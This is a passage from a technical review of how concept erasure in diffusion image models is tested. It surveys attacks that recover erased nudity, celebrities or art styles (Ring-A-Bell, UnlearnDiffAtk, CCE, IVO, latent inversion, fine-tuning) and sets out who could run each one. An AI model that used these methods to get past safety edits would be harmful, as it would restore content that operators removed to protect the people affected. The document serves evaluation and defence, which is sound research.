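Moon and colleagues also had a language model translate 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The original model follows the translations less well, and its NSFW rate falls from 64.7% to 32.2%. The erased models' rates fall too, but not because of the erasure. ESD, for example, drops from 34.3% to 15.9%, about half the original model's rate in both cases. MACE is the exception, with 34.4% in English and 35.4% in translation. The translated rate is slightly higher than the original model's, so the edit seems to have had no effect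 outside English. However, Q16 may have been reacting to something else, because MACE's NSFW edit badly damaged the model's images in general. Translation caused fewer problems for celebrity erasure, presumably because a name is usually spelled the same in all six languages, but AC still went from 2.2% to 12.8%.

### Subclasses and added attributes

A model that no longer draws "a bird" may still draw "a red bird". Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) to test cases like this. They took 79 everyday objects and varied the size, colour and material given in the prompt. Each attribute is either absent or takes one of three values, which gives $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt from the original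 model and from six erased versions. The erasure methods included SPM, which trains a small plug-in adapter, and RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's against word vectors that bring the concept back.

When the prompts covered all variants of an erased object, the image classifier CLIP detected the object in 93% of the original model's images. It still detected the object in 23% of images after RECE, 25% after AdvUnlearn, 29% after MACE, 30% after UCE, 33% after ESD and 34% after SPM. Failures were concentrated in prompts further from the erased word, and each added attribute made the object more likely to return. AdvUnlearn had been trained against adversarial prompts, but it did no better than RECE on these plain ones. These figures may slightly overstate how well erasure worked. The same models often failed to draw objects they should have kept, so general damage may explain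 some of the missing cars and birds.

Saha and colleagues tested broader categories by erasing one of eleven superclasses, such as "vehicle", and then prompting for its members. When prompted for cars, buses and bicycles, the erased models still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of images (Saha and colleagues say eight, but three methods fall just short of 80% for electronics). Only kitchen items and indoor objects showed a large drop for all six methods, to around 60%.

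Whether this counts as a failure of erasure is debatable, because the methods were given only the word "vehicle" and not "bicycle". A company that wanted no vehicles could list every kind, but nobody can write a complete list for nudity or violence. The result also shows that a model can score near-complete erasure on a test that uses only the erased word, even when it has lost almost nothing.

Saha and colleagues also tried erasing an object together with a list of its 63 variants, either all at once or one after another. Erasing them one after another worked considerably better. After the all-at-once edit, the models still drew couches and teddy bears, even though every tested phrase for them was on the list.

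### Indirect descriptions and tests written by language models

A prompt can also leave out the target's name. Someone who wants Superman might ask for a flying hero with a red cape and an S on his chest. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) includes such implicit prompts in a benchmark that tests five erasure methods on 13 metrics, across objects, celebrities, art styles, NSFW content and copyrighted material. It reports that the methods have difficulty suppressing a concept that the prompt refers to only indirectly, as one would expect from edits that act on the target's name. As with attacks, a failure to draw Superman after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure worked unless the original model draws him from the same description.

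Writing such prompts by hand is slow, and researchers have started to give the job to language models. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe STACE, a system of several language-model agents. One agent uses summaries of published papers to propose a way to bring the concept back, a second criticises the proposal, and a third turns it into code. The system then runs the test, checks the images and feeds a summary into the next round. STACE adapts its tests to the erased model, so it is an attack rather than a test with ordinary prompts. But Xue and colleagues also ran simpler tests on the same models, which show how well rewording alone can bring back an erased concept. The figures below are averages of their results for ten concepts erased with ESD, with 100 images per concept and test.

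| Test | Objects | Styles | Characters | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written directly by GPT-5 | 39% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Coreference prompts | 87% | 16% | 1% | 38% | 28% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 86% | 30% | 2% | 84% | 54% |
| STACE | 77% | 52% | 19% | 67% | 20% |

Coreference prompts refer to the concept in other words. For objects, they did as well as Ring-A-Bell's optimised prompts, so researchers who erase airplanes and dogs may not need an attack to find that the model can still generate them. For nudity, Ring-A-Bell recovered more than twice as much as coreference prompts did. GPT-5 did poorly when simply asked for adversarial prompts, so if prompts from a single request to a language model recover little of a concept, that is not evidence that the erasure is strong.

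Xue and colleagues present STACE as the best of six approaches, with an average of 51.1% against 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell. However, the ten Ring-A-Bell results in their table average 48.9%, which reduces STACE's lead to about two points, small enough to be chance. STACE's clearest advantage is on characters. Mickey Mouse and Superman reappeared in 20% and 17% of its images, while most other tests recovered them in 3% or fewer.

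The erasure in this experiment was also fairly light. When Xue and colleagues trained ESD for 500 epochs instead of 200, the share of STACE's ideas that produced at least one image of the target fell from 68% to 39%. They don't report how often the target's plain name still produced it, or how the original model responded to each test, so it is hard to tell how much of the 87% for objects comes from clever wording and how much from an edit that had not worked very well.

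### How far the rates rise under attack

Weng and colleagues measured the gap most cleanly, because they ran Ring-A-Bell on the same templates as their plain-name test and kept everything else fixed. The original model generated the requested object in 96.1% of images from plain prompts and 95.0% under attack, so the attack's prompts still work as requests for the object.

| Model | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell |
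|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The three methods look similar on plain prompts, where UCE and Receler are only 3.5 points apart. Under attack, that difference grows to 22 points. The plain-prompt test ranked the methods in the same order as the attacks did, but it did not show how large the gaps would be.

Results vary a lot between classes, which the averages don't show. Under attack, Receler's rate for automobiles rose from 51% to 79%, while its average over the other nine classes fell from 11% to 8%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they look so different from one another. With ESD, birds seemed the best erased class but were among the less secure. They appeared in 10% of images from plain prompts and 69% under attack, while cats went from 31% to 52%. A low rate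 on plain prompts therefore doesn't show which concepts are safe, even among those erased by the same method.

In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, all seven methods did worse under Ring-A-Bell than on ordinary prompts, relative to the original model. As a share of the original's rate of producing the concept, ESD's rate rose from 22% to 30%, UCE's from 39% to 51% and Receler's from 13% to 22%. The raw rates, averaged over all concepts, barely changed for ESD (14.3% to 14.8%) and UCE (25.0% to 25.2%), because the attack's prompts often failed to produce the concept even in the original model, whose rate fell from 64.9% to 49.1%.

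The two main tables in Chen and colleagues are easy to misread because they cover different models. The first gives reductions on ordinary prompts for models that had all three NSFW themes erased at once. The second gives reductions under Ring-A-Bell for models that had only one theme erased. Comparing them directly suggests that ESD-u became more robust when attacked, because its reduction goes from 5% to 44%. A fair comparison uses the single-theme models for both tests, and Chen and colleagues give those figures in an appendix. The table below adds them for nudity and keeps the misleading column for reference.

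| Method | Three themes erased, ordinary prompts | Nudity erased, I2P | Nudity erased, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| SLD-Strong | 80% | 91% | 51% |
| Negative prompt | 72% | 83% | 6% |
| SalUn | 64% | 81% | 74% |
| SelfD | 56% | 73% | 10% |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 72% | 92% |
| SLD-Medium | 58% | 67% | 3% |
| MACE | 34% | 65% | 92% |
| UCE | 26% | 65% | 49% |
| ESD-u | 5% | 64% | 44% |
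| AC | 29% | 47% | 4% |
| ESD-x | 8% | 42% | 11% |
| SPM | 6% | 8% | 1% |

The negative prompt ranks third of thirteen methods on I2P and tenth under attack. Like SLD-Medium, it seems to push the image away from nudity too weakly to counter a prompt that an optimiser has packed with the concept. The collapse is less complete for the other themes. For violence, the negative prompt falls from 95% on I2P to 51% under attack, and SLD-Medium from 88% to 52%. For horror, the negative prompt falls from 74% to 37%, and SLD-Medium from 68% to 28%.

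SelfD, which uses generated images to learn a direction that opposes the target, scores within a point of AdvUnlearn on I2P, but under attack AdvUnlearn removes 92% of the nudity and SelfD only 10%. Across all thirteen rows, the rank correlation between the two nudity columns is about 0.5, so the I2P ranking partly predicts robustness to this one attack, but not well enough to choose a method by.

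This comparison is still imperfect because I2P and Ring-A-Bell differ in more than whether they use an optimiser, and Chen and colleagues don't say how often the original model produced nudity on the attack's prompts. Weng and colleagues' design is better to copy because the attack starts from the same prompts as the ordinary test.

### Why ordinary prompts are still needed

A good comparison should include ordinary prompts as well as attacks, because some models that resist attacks don't behave well on ordinary requests. In the table above, AdvUnlearn and MACE remove over 90% of the nudity under Ring-A-Bell but only 72% and 65% on I2P. The gap is wider for horror. MACE reduced horror images by 60% under Ring-A-Bell but made them 4% more common on a set of 404 Lexica prompts that Chen and colleagues took from earlier work.

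This is probably because Ring-A-Bell moves the prompt's text vectors towards the concept, which gives an obvious signal to a method that reacts to that direction in the text. Many I2P prompts lead to nudity or horror through mood or suggestive context, so their text gives such a method less to detect.

Ordinary prompts measure everyday leakage, or how often people get the target without trying to defeat the erasure. I2P's low yield is less of a defect for this purpose, because people really wrote its prompts, and many real prompts near a sensitive topic lead to harmless images. But I2P's compilers searched for unpleasant keywords, so it isn't a sample of normal traffic, and its results don't estimate the leakage rate of any actual service. Moon and colleagues' prompts are better for finding out what a model can still draw, while I2P is somewhat closer to what users would see.

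How much weight each kind of test deserves depends on how common attacks are. Let $q$ be the share of the original model's nude images that would come from attack prompts. If I2P stands in for ordinary use and Ring-A-Bell for attacks, the negative prompt lets through a fraction $0.17(1-q) + 0.94q$ of those images, and AdvUnlearn lets through $0.28(1-q) + 0.08q$. The negative prompt therefore lets through fewer images overall when $q$ is below about 0.11, even though it fails almost completely under attack. A hosted service with few determined attackers could be below that threshold. But the calculation treats every image as equally harmful and assumes that attackers use only Ring-A-Bell. An operator who doubts either assumption should give more weight to the results under attack.

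## The attacks and what each one tests

An attack's score depends on where the attack searches as well as on the model. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, give a definition of erasure that shows why. Let $\Pr(u)$ be the probability that someone gives the model the input $u$, and $\Pr(e\mid u)$ the probability that the erased model then draws the target concept $e$. Overall, the model draws the concept with probability

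$$\Pr(e)=\sum_{u}\Pr(u)\,\Pr(e\mid u)\;\le\;\max_{u}\,\Pr(e\mid u).$$

Tests with ordinary prompts estimate the left-hand side for one assumed mix of inputs. An attack searches for the input that reaches the maximum on the right-hand side. The maximum is at least as high as the value for any input the attack finds, and allowing a new kind of input, such as an image, can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. The two sides are equal only if every input is equally likely to produce the concept, although Meng and colleagues call the bound tight. A model can therefore have a high attack success rate and almost no leakage in normal use.

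The inequality also explains why attack inputs become outdated. Once an erasure method has dealt with the worst input, another becomes the worst. The erasure method Dark Miner therefore alternates between finding the current worst input and erasing what it produces.

Six of the attacks below each minimise one of three quantities. In these, $p$ is the prompt or vector being searched for, $c$ is the target's name, and $T$ is the text encoder. The erased and original denoisers are $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_0$, and $\epsilon$ is the noise the attacker added to an example image to get $z_t$.

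| What the search tries to match | Quantity to minimise, in general form | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A text vector $v$ that stands for the concept | $\lVert T(p)-v\rVert^2$ or a similar distance | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion |
| Example images of the concept | $\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)\rVert^2$ | UnlearnDiffAtk, CCE |
| The original model's prediction for the concept's name | $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_0(z_t,c)\rVert^2$ | P4D, IVO |

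The success rates in the 2023 and 2024 papers that introduced the first five attacks are now only of historical interest, because most of the erasure methods those attacks broke had no defence against a search.

### Text searches that ignore the erased model

Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder and doesn't run the denoiser or generate images during its search. It computes a direction for the concept from the differences between the text vectors of prompts that contain the concept and similar prompts that don't. It adds this direction to the vector of an ordinary prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm to search for a string of words whose vector is close to the result.

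If a Ring-A-Bell prompt produces the erased concept, the denoiser still turns vectors near the concept's direction into images of it, even when the prompt's words are strange. Failure is harder to interpret, because the prompt may be a poor request for the concept. The Buzz Lightyear prompts, for example, rarely worked even on the original model. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* describes Ring-A-Bell as primarily an attack for nudity and uses it only for that concept.

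MMA-Diffusion has a text part and an image part, and only the text part tests erasure. The text part searches for a prompt whose text embedding is similar to that of a prompt naming the concept, while avoiding words that a filter would block. The image part alters an image so that the output gets past a safety filter.

The disagreement over whether to call these attacks white-box or black-box is mostly about the text encoder. ESD and UCE leave the encoder unchanged, and anyone can download a copy, so the attacker has full access to one component of the erased model and none to the rest. AdvUnlearn replaces the encoder. A search on the public encoder then uses a mapping from words to vectors that the erased model no longer uses, so a low Ring-A-Bell score for AdvUnlearn partly reflects this mismatch. Repeating the search on the new encoder would be a harder test.

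### Text searches that use the erased model

P4D (Prompting4Debugging) gives the original model the target's name and the erased model a candidate prompt. It changes the prompt until the two models predict similar noise. The erased model should then generate what the original would have.

UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the original model. It adds noise to an example image of the concept, then searches for words that, when put in front of the prompt, help the erased model predict that noise. This works because, as Meng and colleagues explain, a diffusion model is more likely to generate an image from a given text when its denoising error on that image is lower.

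Both searches are harder because words are discrete. The gradient shows which way to move a word's vector, but there may be no word in that direction. The search then has to use a nearby word, which loses some of the improvement.

If the search succeeds, a person could type a prompt that brings the concept back. This is about the most worrying result for a hosted service, although a customer without the weights would have trouble finding that prompt. A failed search is weak evidence that the erasure holds unless the search is known to work in that setting.

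In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on nine erased models, using each attack's published or default settings. Averaged over the nine models and six concepts, P4D succeeded in 7% of cases, Ring-A-Bell in 11% and UnlearnDiffAtk in 52%. The models had weaknesses that text could exploit, but P4D and Ring-A-Bell, two of the three text attacks, mostly missed them.

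P4D's images also had an average CLIPScore of only 11 against the original prompts, compared with 29 for the best attack in the study. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text, so P4D's prompts had probably drifted away from the concept. If P4D had been the only attack used, nine models would have appeared robust.

### Why a vector can do more than a word

Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE) is the attack that Pham and colleagues used on seven erasure methods in 2023. It relies on textual inversion, a technique that people normally use to teach an image model about their own dog or sofa. Given a few example images, textual inversion learns a vector $v$ for a made-up word:

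$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,[p,v])\rVert^2.$$

Here $[p,v]$ is an ordinary prompt with the new vector $v$ inserted. The quantity is the same as in UnlearnDiffAtk, but $v$ doesn't have to be the vector of a real word.

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, each with a fixed vector of 768 numbers. A typed prompt can use only one of these vectors at each position. CCE can use any vector in the 768-dimensional space, so its best vector is always at least as good as the best token. The best vector is also easier to find, because the search can follow the gradient without having to return to a real token.

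This doesn't make CCE stronger than every text attack. The argument holds for a single position, but typed prompts have many, and one free vector can't imitate every sequence of words. An attack with a larger space at each position can therefore miss something that a few extra words would find. When Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk on the same seven erased models, textual inversion recovered much more from UCE (71% against 27%), but UnlearnDiffAtk recovered more from gradient ascent (6.5% against 0.6%).

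The attack's results are also harder to interpret because the vector is so unconstrained. Choosing one token out of 49,408 conveys about 16 bits of information, while a vector of 768 numbers can hold thousands of bits. The vector could therefore carry the concept in from the example images, a possibility that Pham and colleagues tested with handwritten digits. Newer results suggest that this is still a concern.

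In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, CCE produced Van Gogh's style in 65.5% of cases on the original model and 95.5% on a model erased with RACE, an adversarially trained method. Models erased with UCE and one other method also scored above the original. Erasure is unlikely to have improved a model's knowledge of Van Gogh, so the rate probably also depends on how well the search happens to fit a vector to each model. A high CCE rate shows that someone with the weights can make the model produce the concept, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept the model retains.

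Weng and colleagues point out that people often use learned vectors to personalise their images, so a vector is a realistic input for a downloaded model. For a hosted service, an attack that uses one matters only if customers can upload their own vectors.

### Giving the model part of the picture

Several probes keep the text prompt unchanged and either give the model some visual information or change how it samples. Their results are easy to overinterpret, because the more of the concept the tester supplies, the less retained knowledge the model needs to generate it.

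Latent inversion takes a picture of the concept, runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that would produce it, then runs the sampler forwards from that noise. When Weng and colleagues did both steps on the erased model with an empty prompt, the erased concept appeared in over 92% of images for each of ESD, UCE and Receler.

The sampler alone could explain this apparently complete failure of erasure. A deterministic sampler follows a path from noise to image. If the steps are small, following that path backwards and then forwards returns roughly the same picture, whatever the model has learned. A model never trained on images of airplanes should therefore also reproduce a picture of one fairly well.

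Finding the noise on the original model and then running the erased model forwards makes the test more informative, because the two paths differ. Checking whether the noise looks like an ordinary random draw also helps. If it does, a customer might come across the concept by trying enough seeds.

In inpainting, the tester hides part of a picture and the model fills in the gap. This needs very little access, because many image editors offer it. Lu and colleagues report that an ImageNet classifier or a style classifier still recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of images across the seven erased models, compared with 78% for the original. Gradient ascent, which scored 0.6% on plain prompts, reached 62% with inpainting. But the classifiers saw the whole picture, including the part that had stayed visible, so these percentages are very weak evidence about the erasure.

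The CLIP scores for the hidden region alone are more useful. They range from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model. The task vector method, which trains a model towards the concept and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, scored 25.9. It had resisted textual inversion but could still fill in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

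Lu and colleagues count gradient ascent and STEREO as the methods that fill in little or nothing meaningful. The scores support this for STEREO, but gradient ascent scores 24.8, higher than the 23.9 for ESD-u, which they classify as merely avoiding the concept. The visible part of the picture may also reveal much of the concept, so a model could continue Van Gogh's swirls even if it had retained nothing about Van Gogh.

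Completion, in which the erased model finishes a picture that the original model began, has a similar problem. STEREO's rate was 21% when the original model had done ten of the fifty steps, but 3% when it had done five, so the result depends heavily on how finished the picture already was. The ideal control would be to give the same partly finished images to a model never trained on images of churches.

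### Adding noise during sampling

In their last probe, Lu and colleagues add extra random noise to the latent after each denoising step, without supplying an image or optimising anything. If an erased model has only learned to steer away from the concept, the noise may push the latent off that course and let the model generate the concept again. They run the probe several times and keep the image that best matches the concept.

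The probe's main lesson may be that users can partly undo erasure just by switching to an ordinary sampler. With a deterministic sampler, the erased models produced the target close to 0% of the time. With standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise, the rate was 13% to 14% for ESD-u, 20% to 21% for ESD-x and 17% to 18% for UCE. The probe raised these rates to 28%, 31% and 22%, so most of UCE's recovery came from the noise that standard samplers add. A paper that tests only with a deterministic sampler may therefore overstate how well a method erases a concept.

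Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a positive probability of appearing. The measured rates are better evidence, because the proof assumes what is in question, that the model has retained some trace of the concept, and because a positive probability can be too small to matter.

The table below shows their results for ten objects and three art styles. Each figure is the percentage of images in which the classifiers recognised the target.

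| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
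| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |

RECE looks about as robust as gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk, but almost as weak as ESD-x under textual inversion. On four of the seven models (ESD-u, ESD-x, RECE and the task vector), added noise, which takes no optimisation, either beat UnlearnDiffAtk by more than a point or was within a point of it.

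Lu and colleagues conclude that textual inversion is the strongest probe overall, but they also show cases where it failed and a weaker probe worked. For instance, adding noise brought back churches in models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO after both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

Besides running the attacks, Lu and colleagues look at what a model generates in place of the target as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one consistent substitute. The two ESD variants produced a wide mix of images, much as a model does with an empty prompt. This fits the distinction Lu and colleagues make between removing a concept and avoiding it, with ESD on the avoidance side. The evidence is indirect, though, and they acknowledge that a method that only avoids the concept can also settle on a consistent substitute.

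### Optimised images and starting noise

The newest attacks combine visual information with a search. RECALL takes a reference image and adjusts its latent until the erased model, given that image along with the text, draws the concept. IVO, the attack that Li and colleagues introduce, adjusts the starting noise instead. It first finds noise for a reference picture by latent inversion on the original model, then changes the noise to reduce

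$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_T,c)-\epsilon_0(z_T,c)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_T,c)-\epsilon_0(z_T^{(0)},\varnothing)\rVert^2.$$

$z_T^{(0)}$ is the noise that the search starts from, and $z_T$ is its current version. The first term is P4D's objective, but with the prompt fixed and the noise free to change. The second term keeps the prediction close to the original model's prediction from the initial noise with no prompt. Li and colleagues include it to keep the image faithful to the prompt, because an attack can also score well with odd images that the detector misclassifies.

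Across the nine erased models, RECALL and IVO succeeded in 71% and 70% of cases, well above UnlearnDiffAtk's 52%. IVO's images also matched the prompts better than those of any other attack. Unlike attacks that optimise the prompt, IVO leaves it as a plain request for the concept, so a filter that checks prompts for strange wording would not flag it.

IVO has the same weakness as latent inversion. Its starting noise comes from a picture of the concept, and the second term pulls the result towards what that noise already encodes. An attack also counts as successful if any of 30 candidate images contains the target. A 70% success rate therefore shows that well-chosen noise can still lead the erased models to the concept, but not how much of the concept came from the model and how much from the picture. Running the original model from the inverted noise with no prompt, and the erased model from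 the same noise before any optimisation, would help separate the two.

### Recovery through later fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It tests how little training is needed to make the erased model draw the concept again.

How to interpret a fine-tuning attack depends on the training images. Weng and colleagues cite George and others, who revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few examples. This matters to anyone releasing weights, but it is weak evidence that the model had retained the concept, since fine-tuning on a few photos can also teach a model a face that was absent from its earlier training data. Testing for retention requires comparing how much training it takes to restore the erased concept with how much it takes to teach the model a similar new one. If restoring the erased concept takes much less training, the model probably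 retained some of it.

Training on unrelated images is more revealing. Li and colleagues cite a study in which an erased concept reappeared after fine-tuning on data unrelated to it. The data couldn't have taught the model the concept, so the weights must have retained it. Someone who downloads an erased model and trains it on pictures of their own furniture might also undo the erasure by accident.

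Some methods try to make later fine-tuning less effective. Kim and Qi describe one, IMMA, which adjusts the weights before release. Such a method could do poorly against prompt attacks and well against fine-tuning, or the reverse. Averaging the two results would hide the difference, so fine-tuning belongs in a separate column, preferably as a curve of concept recovery against the amount of training. This column doesn't matter much for a model that only its owner can modify.

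### Who could run each attack

| Attack or probe | What the attacker needs | What changes | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | Prompt | Customer of a hosted service |
| MMA-Diffusion (text part) | Text encoder | Prompt | Customer of a hosted service |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Erased model, example image | Words added to the prompt | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |
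| P4D | Both models | Prompt | Developer testing the model |
| CCE | Erased model, example images | One word vector | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |
| Latent inversion | Either model, example image | Starting noise | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |
| Inpainting | An editing feature, part of a picture | Visible context | Customer of an image editor |
| Completion | Both models | Half-finished latent | Developer testing the model |
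| Added noise | Control of the sampler | Sampling path | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |
| RECALL | Erased model, reference image | Input image | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |
| IVO | Both models, reference image | Starting noise | Developer testing the model |
| Fine-tuning | Erased model, training images | Weights | Someone who has downloaded the erased model |

P4D, completion and IVO all use the original model. An outsider who has that model can prompt it for the concept and doesn't need to attack the erased version, so these three attacks are mainly diagnostic tools for developers. However, an attacker could also work out a prompt on public models and then use it on a hosted service built from them.

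White-box attacks on an erased copy of Stable Diffusion test whether the erasure method works, but they give the attacker no new ability because the original weights are public. They would be a practical threat if a company released only an erased model and kept the original private.

Every attack in the table also assumes that the attacker knows which concept was erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) shows that an attacker with the weights from before and after erasure can find this out. Its method, TRACER, identifies the erased concepts by comparing the two sets of weights, usually within seconds and without generating an image. Revealing these concepts can itself be harmful. If a company erases a few people from a model to protect their privacy, the list of their names may be more sensitive than any image the original model can generate.

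### Choosing attacks for a suite

Recent comparisons differ a lot in what they cover. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* largely follows the protocol used for STEREO, including its prompts for styles and objects, so it represents that protocol here.

| Suite | Attacks and probes | What these search over or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-Learn leaderboard | Includes Ring-A-Bell | Text |
| HUB (Moon and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell | Text |
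| M-ErasureBench (Weng and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell, textual inversion, latent inversion | Text, word vectors, starting noise |
| STEREO protocol (*To Erase, or Not to Erase*) | Ring-A-Bell for nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk, CCE | Text, word vectors |
| Li and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, RECALL, IVO, with fine-tuning as a separate test | Text, images, starting noise, weights |
| Lu and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, textual inversion, inpainting, completion, added noise | Text, word vectors, images, sampling path |

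The number of attacks in a suite is a poor measure of how thorough it is. Li and colleagues used three prompt attacks, and UnlearnDiffAtk had the highest average success rate of the three on all nine erased models, so dropping Ring-A-Bell and P4D would not have changed any model's highest average. But RECALL beat UnlearnDiffAtk on all nine. It raised STEREO's highest average from 25% to 50%, and IVO raised it to 60%.

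Prompt attacks overlap because they all send real words through the text encoder, so one defence can stop several of them. AdvUnlearn is the clearest case. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, it limited UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 5% for nudity, 4% for Van Gogh and 2% for garbage trucks, and Ring-A-Bell's to 3% for nudity. CCE succeeded in 68%, 55% and 91% of cases for the same three concepts. Adding a third prompt attack would probably have produced another low success rate and made AdvUnlearn look even safer.

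The overlap is only partial. On a model that AC had edited to erase nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 27% of cases and Ring-A-Bell in 89%, even though Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the erased model. Ring-A-Bell may have done better because it can replace the whole prompt, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk only adds words to the front. It seems reasonable to include one prompt attack of each type, and to add a third only if it finds something the others miss.

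Covering more search spaces doesn't always change the order of the methods either. In Li and colleagues' results, Ring-A-Bell and IVO rank the nine erased models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although their average success rates are 11% and 70%. Ring-A-Bell, which takes less compute, would have been enough to rank those nine methods, but its low success rates would have badly misled someone deciding whether any of them was safe enough to release.

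The choice of attacks can favour the method a paper proposes. STEREO trains against word vectors, and the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* uses textual inversion to find further directions to remove. CCE is also based on textual inversion, so both methods have in effect been trained against it. Their rates of 5% and 3% for nudity under CCE show that this training worked. A suite also needs at least one attack in a space the method didn't train on, such as images or starting noise, to test whether the concept is hard to reach by other routes. IVO is such an attack for STEREO, and its rate is 60%.

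## Running the attacks on equal terms

An attack success rate depends on both the attack and the model, so the rates for two models are comparable only if the attack was run on equal terms against both. The attack's name is not enough to establish this, because "Ring-A-Bell", for instance, can mean a file of ready-made prompts or a new search against each model.

### Fixed inputs and fresh searches

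With a fixed attack set, researchers search for adversarial inputs once, usually on another model, and give the same inputs to every erased model. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. A re-optimised attack repeats the search against each erased model, which takes more compute but tests each model with inputs tailored to it.

If a fixed input does not bring the concept back, the erasure may be robust, or the input may not transfer from the model it was made for.

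Weng and colleagues measured how much this matters for learned word vectors. They trained a vector for each reference picture for 1,500 steps, using either the erased model or the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then generated images with it in the erased model. In a third version, they added slight random noise to the picture before training the vector on the original model. The table gives the share of images that contained the erased object.

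| Model | Plain prompts | Vector from the original model | Vector from the original model, noisy pictures | Vector from the erased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 91.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 35.7% | 54.2% | 90.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 56.0% |

With the fixed vectors, Receler looks slightly safer under attack than on plain prompts, but a fresh search raises its rate from 12% to 56%. The order of the methods is also less stable than the fixed-vector results suggest. With noisy pictures, UCE is 20 points better than ESD, but after a fresh search they are less than a point apart. Results for a single class can differ even more between attacks. Horses were recovered from UCE in 8% of images with fixed vectors and 99% with fresh searches, and dogs were recovered from Receler in 1% and 92%.

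The noisy pictures show that fixed sets also differ in strength. ESD's rate rose from 41% to 74% although ESD itself had not changed. Weng and colleagues think the noise causes the learned vector to drift in meaning, which makes it harder to suppress.

*TEA*'s black-box test uses existing sets of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. Its white-box test uses UnlearnDiffAtk and "white-box variants" of Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, but the paper doesn't explain what the variants change or how long they search. Presumably they repeat the search on each model's own text encoder. If so, the change matters only for methods that alter the encoder. ESD and UCE keep the public encoder, so a new search against them would produce much the same prompts.

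This matters for *TEA*'s conclusion that erasing a concept in the text encoder is more robust. On the fixed sets, the attacks' average success rate was between 1.1% and 1.4% against AdvUnlearn, the paper's own method, and DES, which also fine-tunes the encoder, compared with 33% against ESD and 43% against UCE. But the fixed prompts suit the public encoder, which the first three models no longer use.

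A smaller test in the same paper, on models with ten celebrities erased, provides better evidence. UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search against each model, and it succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases against the three encoder methods, compared with 76% for UCE and 92% for ESD. Each rate is based on only 50 images, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The conclusion therefore seems right for attacks that use prompts.

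A fixed prompt set can also become much less effective when the base model changes. The three prompt sets in *TEA* succeeded in 86% to 98% of cases on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 38% to 47% on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5. The Ring-A-Bell sets used on the two models seem to differ, since the percentages imply 107 prompts for 1.4 and 79 for 3.5.

The paper's three examples from the newer set are ordinary English sentences that mention nudity or a topless woman, unlike the strange strings that a genetic algorithm tends to produce. If the other prompts are similar, the drop from 38% to 6% after erasure shows that the method works on explicit requests, but it is little evidence of how the method would do against an optimised attack.

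### What the attack budget includes

A re-optimised attack can use any amount of computation, so a paper has to report the attack's budget for its success rate to mean much. The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether to release a model should run the attack for as long as it can, while a study of casual misuse might allow only a few tries.

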